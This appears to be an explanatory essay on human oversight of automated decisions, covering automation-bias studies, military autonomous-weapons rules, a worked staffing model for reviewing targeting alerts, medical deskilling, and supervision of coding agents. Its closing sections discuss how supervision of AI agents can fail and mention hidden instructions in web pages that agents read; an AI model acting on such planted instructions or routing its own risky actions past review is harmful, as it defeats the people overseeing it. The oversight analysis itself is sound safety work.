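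If people and the AI made mistakes independently, people could tell good advice from bad with the birds but not with the reviews. Exactly one of the two would have been right on about 48% of the reviews. To score 69% overall, the pair must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of them. With the birds, exactly one would have been right about 36% of the time, and the pair must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those cases.

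The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. Researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, so luck will sometimes have raised its score. An army often has to choose without knowing which will be better in the conditions ahead. A detector may beat a soldier in open ground but lose to the same soldier in rubble, so it has no single rank in the table.

Newer evidence supports this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, even people with the richest display would have done better by accepting all of the AI system's advice. AI has also improved greatly since June 2023, so it probably outperforms people in more tasks now, and giving a human the final say tended to reduce accuracy in such tasks.

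Even if requiring human approval makes decisions to kill less accurate, that isn't a good argument for removing people from those decisions, because approval has other purposes. A person can also notice that a correctly identified fighter is surrendering, or answer to a court afterwards. But an army should know how much accuracy it loses by requiring approval, if any.

Vaccaro and colleagues think experimenters might have got better results by giving the AI only the parts of a task it does clearly better than people. The soldier who follows the detector only in open ground does something like this. The idea is promising, but only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

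### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must show the system's status, make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures.

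Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this extra review if they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to be exempt, even though Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. It would still have to meet the requirements for testing and clear controls.

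The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They blame a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because it only gives advice. The law of war still applies to any strike that follows, but the software that proposed it isn't subject to the directive's rules on testing and controls.

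On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive by September 3 and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. It also proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the rules. On August 13, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), still showed the 2023 version. One obstacle is continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, which Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

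Congress may add its own requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that describes in more detail what human judgment involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

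Other countries use similarly open-ended phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could reasonably read either phrase as allowing 20 seconds per target or requiring 20 minutes. That flexibility helps when a missile is approaching, but it also means that few decisions would clearly break the rules.

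Two international texts mention automation bias. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which isn't legally binding, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. According to the text quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Both passages address only over-reliance on machines. A unit could comply by teaching its members to distrust everything the software recommends, without anyone counting how often they rejected good advice.

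The European Union's AI Act is more specific but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

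### Rules for designing the work

An organisation needs more concrete instructions than "appropriate" judgment. In the table, "tested" means an experiment tested the measure itself, "inferred" means the support comes from related evidence, and "judgment" means the measure rests mainly on common sense or views about fairness.

| Design rule | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give the approver time to check | Tested on civilians, with mixed results | Hurried people gave the machine's answer more weight, but people with time often left it unused |
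| Supply evidence that doesn't come from the machine | Inferred | People deferred most when they had nothing to check |
| Give the approver authority to refuse | Judgment | A check has no effect if the approver can't act on it |
| Record the person's view before showing the advice | Tested on civilians and doctors, with mixed results | It reduced overtrust in one experiment, but some doctors clung to their own mistakes |
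| Count wrong advice followed and right advice rejected separately | Inferred | A single accuracy score can hide a rise in either error |
| Don't let one fault condemn all the machines | Inferred | One unreliable aid can lower trust in a reliable one |
| Make replacement robots easy to learn | Inferred from interviews | A bomb technician said that relearning the controls was what bothered him about losing a robot |
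| Assign responsibility before deployment, in proportion to control | Judgment | It is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't change |
| Record who set thresholds and time limits | Judgment | Investigators can't otherwise trace a bad approval to the orders behind it |

A second source of evidence helps only if it could contradict the first. An officer who checks a recommendation against a map may be looking at a symbol that the same software put there, so a report from troops nearby is a better check. A second reviewer also needs to judge independently. In the NASA experiments, pairs who relied on the same aid missed about as much as people working alone, so the second reviewer should record a view before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

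A reviewer's authority to refuse has to hold even when a higher-ranking officer disagrees. A reviewer who must persuade a colonel to cancel a strike has less authority than one whose refusal stops the strike until someone produces new evidence. Commanders may need to overrule refusals in an emergency, but they should do it in writing and under their own names. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes junior soldiers more willing to object.

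When one robot fails, a unit should withdraw the others from a task only if they are likely to share the fault, for example because they all run the same software. If all the robots in a fleet had the same controls, a lost robot would be easier to replace, and units would have one less practical reason to keep a familiar machine out of danger. But shared controls should not hide differences between robots. If a new robot's gripper closes faster, for example, the operator needs to know before using it to pick up a detonator.

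### Four people and 200 alerts

A hypothetical team shows how much time these rules would take. Software scans drone video of the roads behind a front and sends the team 200 alerts a day, each labeling one vehicle as hostile or civilian. Three people review the alerts and a leader manages the work. Each reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts, so the team has 1,080 minutes of review time a day, or 5.4 minutes per alert.

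Suppose a first look takes two minutes. The reviewer watches the video without seeing the software's label, writes down a judgment and a reason, and only then sees the label. If the judgment and the label are both "civilian", the reviewer closes the alert. Otherwise the alert needs a full check, which takes ten more minutes and includes recent pictures from another source and a call to troops in the area.

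The leader also slips in ten test alerts a day with known answers. All ten are labeled "hostile", but five show civilian trucks. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The reviewers know that some alerts are tests but not which ones, and the system removes each test before it reaches anyone who could fire.

First looks at 210 items take 420 minutes. The remaining 660 minutes allow 66 full checks. Ten of these are used for the tests, leaving 56 for real alerts. If 70 real alerts need a full check that day, 14 have to wait, and no one may approve a strike based on them until they are checked.

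The commander can add reviewers, raise the software's threshold so that it sends fewer doubtful alerts, or accept 56 full checks. Checking all 210 items fully would take 2,520 minutes and require seven reviewers instead of three. Having two people make each full check separately would cut the number of full checks from 66 to 33, or 23 after the tests. The commander could also order the three reviewers to check all 70 alerts, which would leave about eight minutes for each full check instead of ten. That may be sensible in an emergency, but the record should show who gave the order.

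Reviewing the roughly 1,000 targets that US and Israeli forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran would take 200 hours at 12 minutes each, or about 34 reviewers working six hours each. If a proper check took two hours, it would need about 330 people, still far fewer than the 2,000 or so in the targeting cell of 2003. Armies that use software to save staff could assign some of those people to checking targets. A faster pace of strikes means an army needs more reviewers, but it doesn't make checking impossible unless each target is urgent.

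### Reading the test results

The leader learns very little from one day of tests. A team that follows 20% of wrong labels would catch all five wrong ones on about a third of days. After 20 working days, the leader has results for 100 wrong labels and 100 right ones. If the team followed 20 of the wrong ones, its true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Each reviewer will have seen only about 33 wrong labels, too few to rank individuals fairly.

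Suppose the leader then gives a talk about automation bias, and the next month's results look like this.

| | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels followed, out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| All errors, out of 200 | 30 | 40 |

The first row alone would make the talk look like a success and the last row alone a failure, so to judge it the leader also needs to know how often the software is wrong in practice. Suppose that 56 real "hostile" labels get a full check each day, and that 50 are right and six are wrong. Before the talk, the team would approve 1.2 wrong labels a day and reject five right ones. Afterwards, it would approve 0.6 wrong labels and reject 15 right ones. The team would reject about 17 more right labels for each wrong approval the talk prevented.

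Some commanders would accept missing trucks to avoid killing civilians, while others would say that the missed trucks carry shells that will kill civilians elsewhere. Separate counts don't settle this disagreement, but they let commanders discuss the trade-off. With those counts, the leader can also look at which correct labels the team began to reject, which is a better remedy than general suspicion.

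Planted errors might also keep people alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. But if reviewers learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the video is a little too clear, the results will overstate how well the team performs.

Before the first shift, the army should write down what each person is responsible for. The commander is responsible for the threshold, the number of reviewers and the minimum time per check. The official who accepted the software is responsible for the tests that supported its stated error rate. The leader is responsible for reporting when alerts exceed the team's capacity, and each reviewer for checking honestly. If the commander cuts the full check from ten minutes to two, most of the responsibility for mistakes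 that a ten-minute check would have caught moves to the commander.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a simpler proposal, that one named person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement that involves such software. Somebody would at least have to explain a bad strike, but it would be unfair if that person were usually the last reviewer. They also want the software to keep a readable record of its reasoning. This would help investigators but may not fully explain how the software reached its answer, so the army should also keep the video, the reviewer's first view and a log of what the reviewer opened.

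### Medicine and the loss of skill

Hospitals could adopt most of these rules more easily than armies could, because a biopsy or a patient's return visit often shows later whether the machine's advice was right. A radiology department could therefore use real cases as well as planted ones to count how often radiologists followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

Medicine also provides the best-known recent evidence that using AI can weaken the skill an overseer needs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795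 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the software caused it. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was absent. But the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random to use the software, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres performed many more examinations in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests the patients or the workload had changed too, and loss of skill may explain only part of the fall.

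The possibility is still serious for oversight design, because an approver whose skill is fading becomes a weaker check without anybody noticing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of the same problem in targeting. The requirement to record a view first might help. The invented team's reviewers would make 200 unaided judgments a day, and the leader could see from the test cases whether those judgments were getting worse. It is unknown whether a two-minute first look is enough practice to preserve the skill of a full examination.

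Asking for more evidence is a better default in most of medicine than in combat. A radiologist who doubts the software can usually order another scan, but an officer who asks for another look at a target may lose sight of it.

### Supervising software agents

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, face a version of the 200-alert problem. A coding agent may ask many times an hour for permission to edit a file, run a command or install a package. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of such requests.

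That figure alone doesn't show that they approve too readily, since a perfect supervisor would approve 95% of requests if 95% were harmless. To tell whether they do, we would need to know how many harmful requests are among the 93% they approved.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

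Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the new method may be a good way to use limited attention. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval probably does more in each turn, which gives people more to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per action may not have risen. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The data don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

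Fewer, more careful approvals would probably suit this work. If a programmer has an hour a day to review 200 requests from an agent, each request gets 18 seconds. If only ten concern actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and the agent can safely do the rest in a restricted copy of the system, the programmer can spend six minutes on each of those ten. This recommendation is an inference from the evidence about time and checking, and it depends on someone sorting the requests correctly. If the agent sorts them, the programmer is relying on it to identify which of its own actions need supervision.

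Planted tests would work well here, because a company can insert a harmful request and block the action before it takes effect. Recording the person's view first is less practical, because a programmer who had to work out each change before seeing the agent's version would be doing most of the agent's job.

### Limits on borrowing from the military

Armies have more control over their operators than most organisations do. Kahn suggests that they could become better than companies at managing AI because they can impose training, testing and procedures. A software company can't require its customers to complete a course or stop after six hours, so it may have to replace rules that depend on discipline with product features, such as a delay before an irreversible action.

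Having a person approve a machine's decisions doesn't suit every job. The safety driver in a test car, for example, has no alerts to review or decisions to approve. Most of the time nothing happens, but when something does, the driver may have only a few seconds to react. A company can't test a driver's attention by planting a false pedestrian on a public road, so it has to use a simulator or a closed track, where drivers know they are being watched. For this kind of work, limiting where the car can drive may be safer than expecting a person to stay ready for hours.

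Military experience is also a doubtful guide to ordinary hospital work, because soldiers face enemies who may try to fool the software, for example by disguising a truck, whereas tumours don't adapt to a hospital's detector. Supervising a software agent is closer to the soldier's situation, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

Replacing software can also be harder to notice than replacing a robot. A bomb technician can see that a new robot has arrived and practise with it, but a hospital's diagnostic program can change overnight while its screen looks the same. A doctor who had learned where the old version failed may go on checking for mistakes that the new one no longer makes. The supplier should tell users what changed, and the hospital should run its test cases again before relying on the old results.
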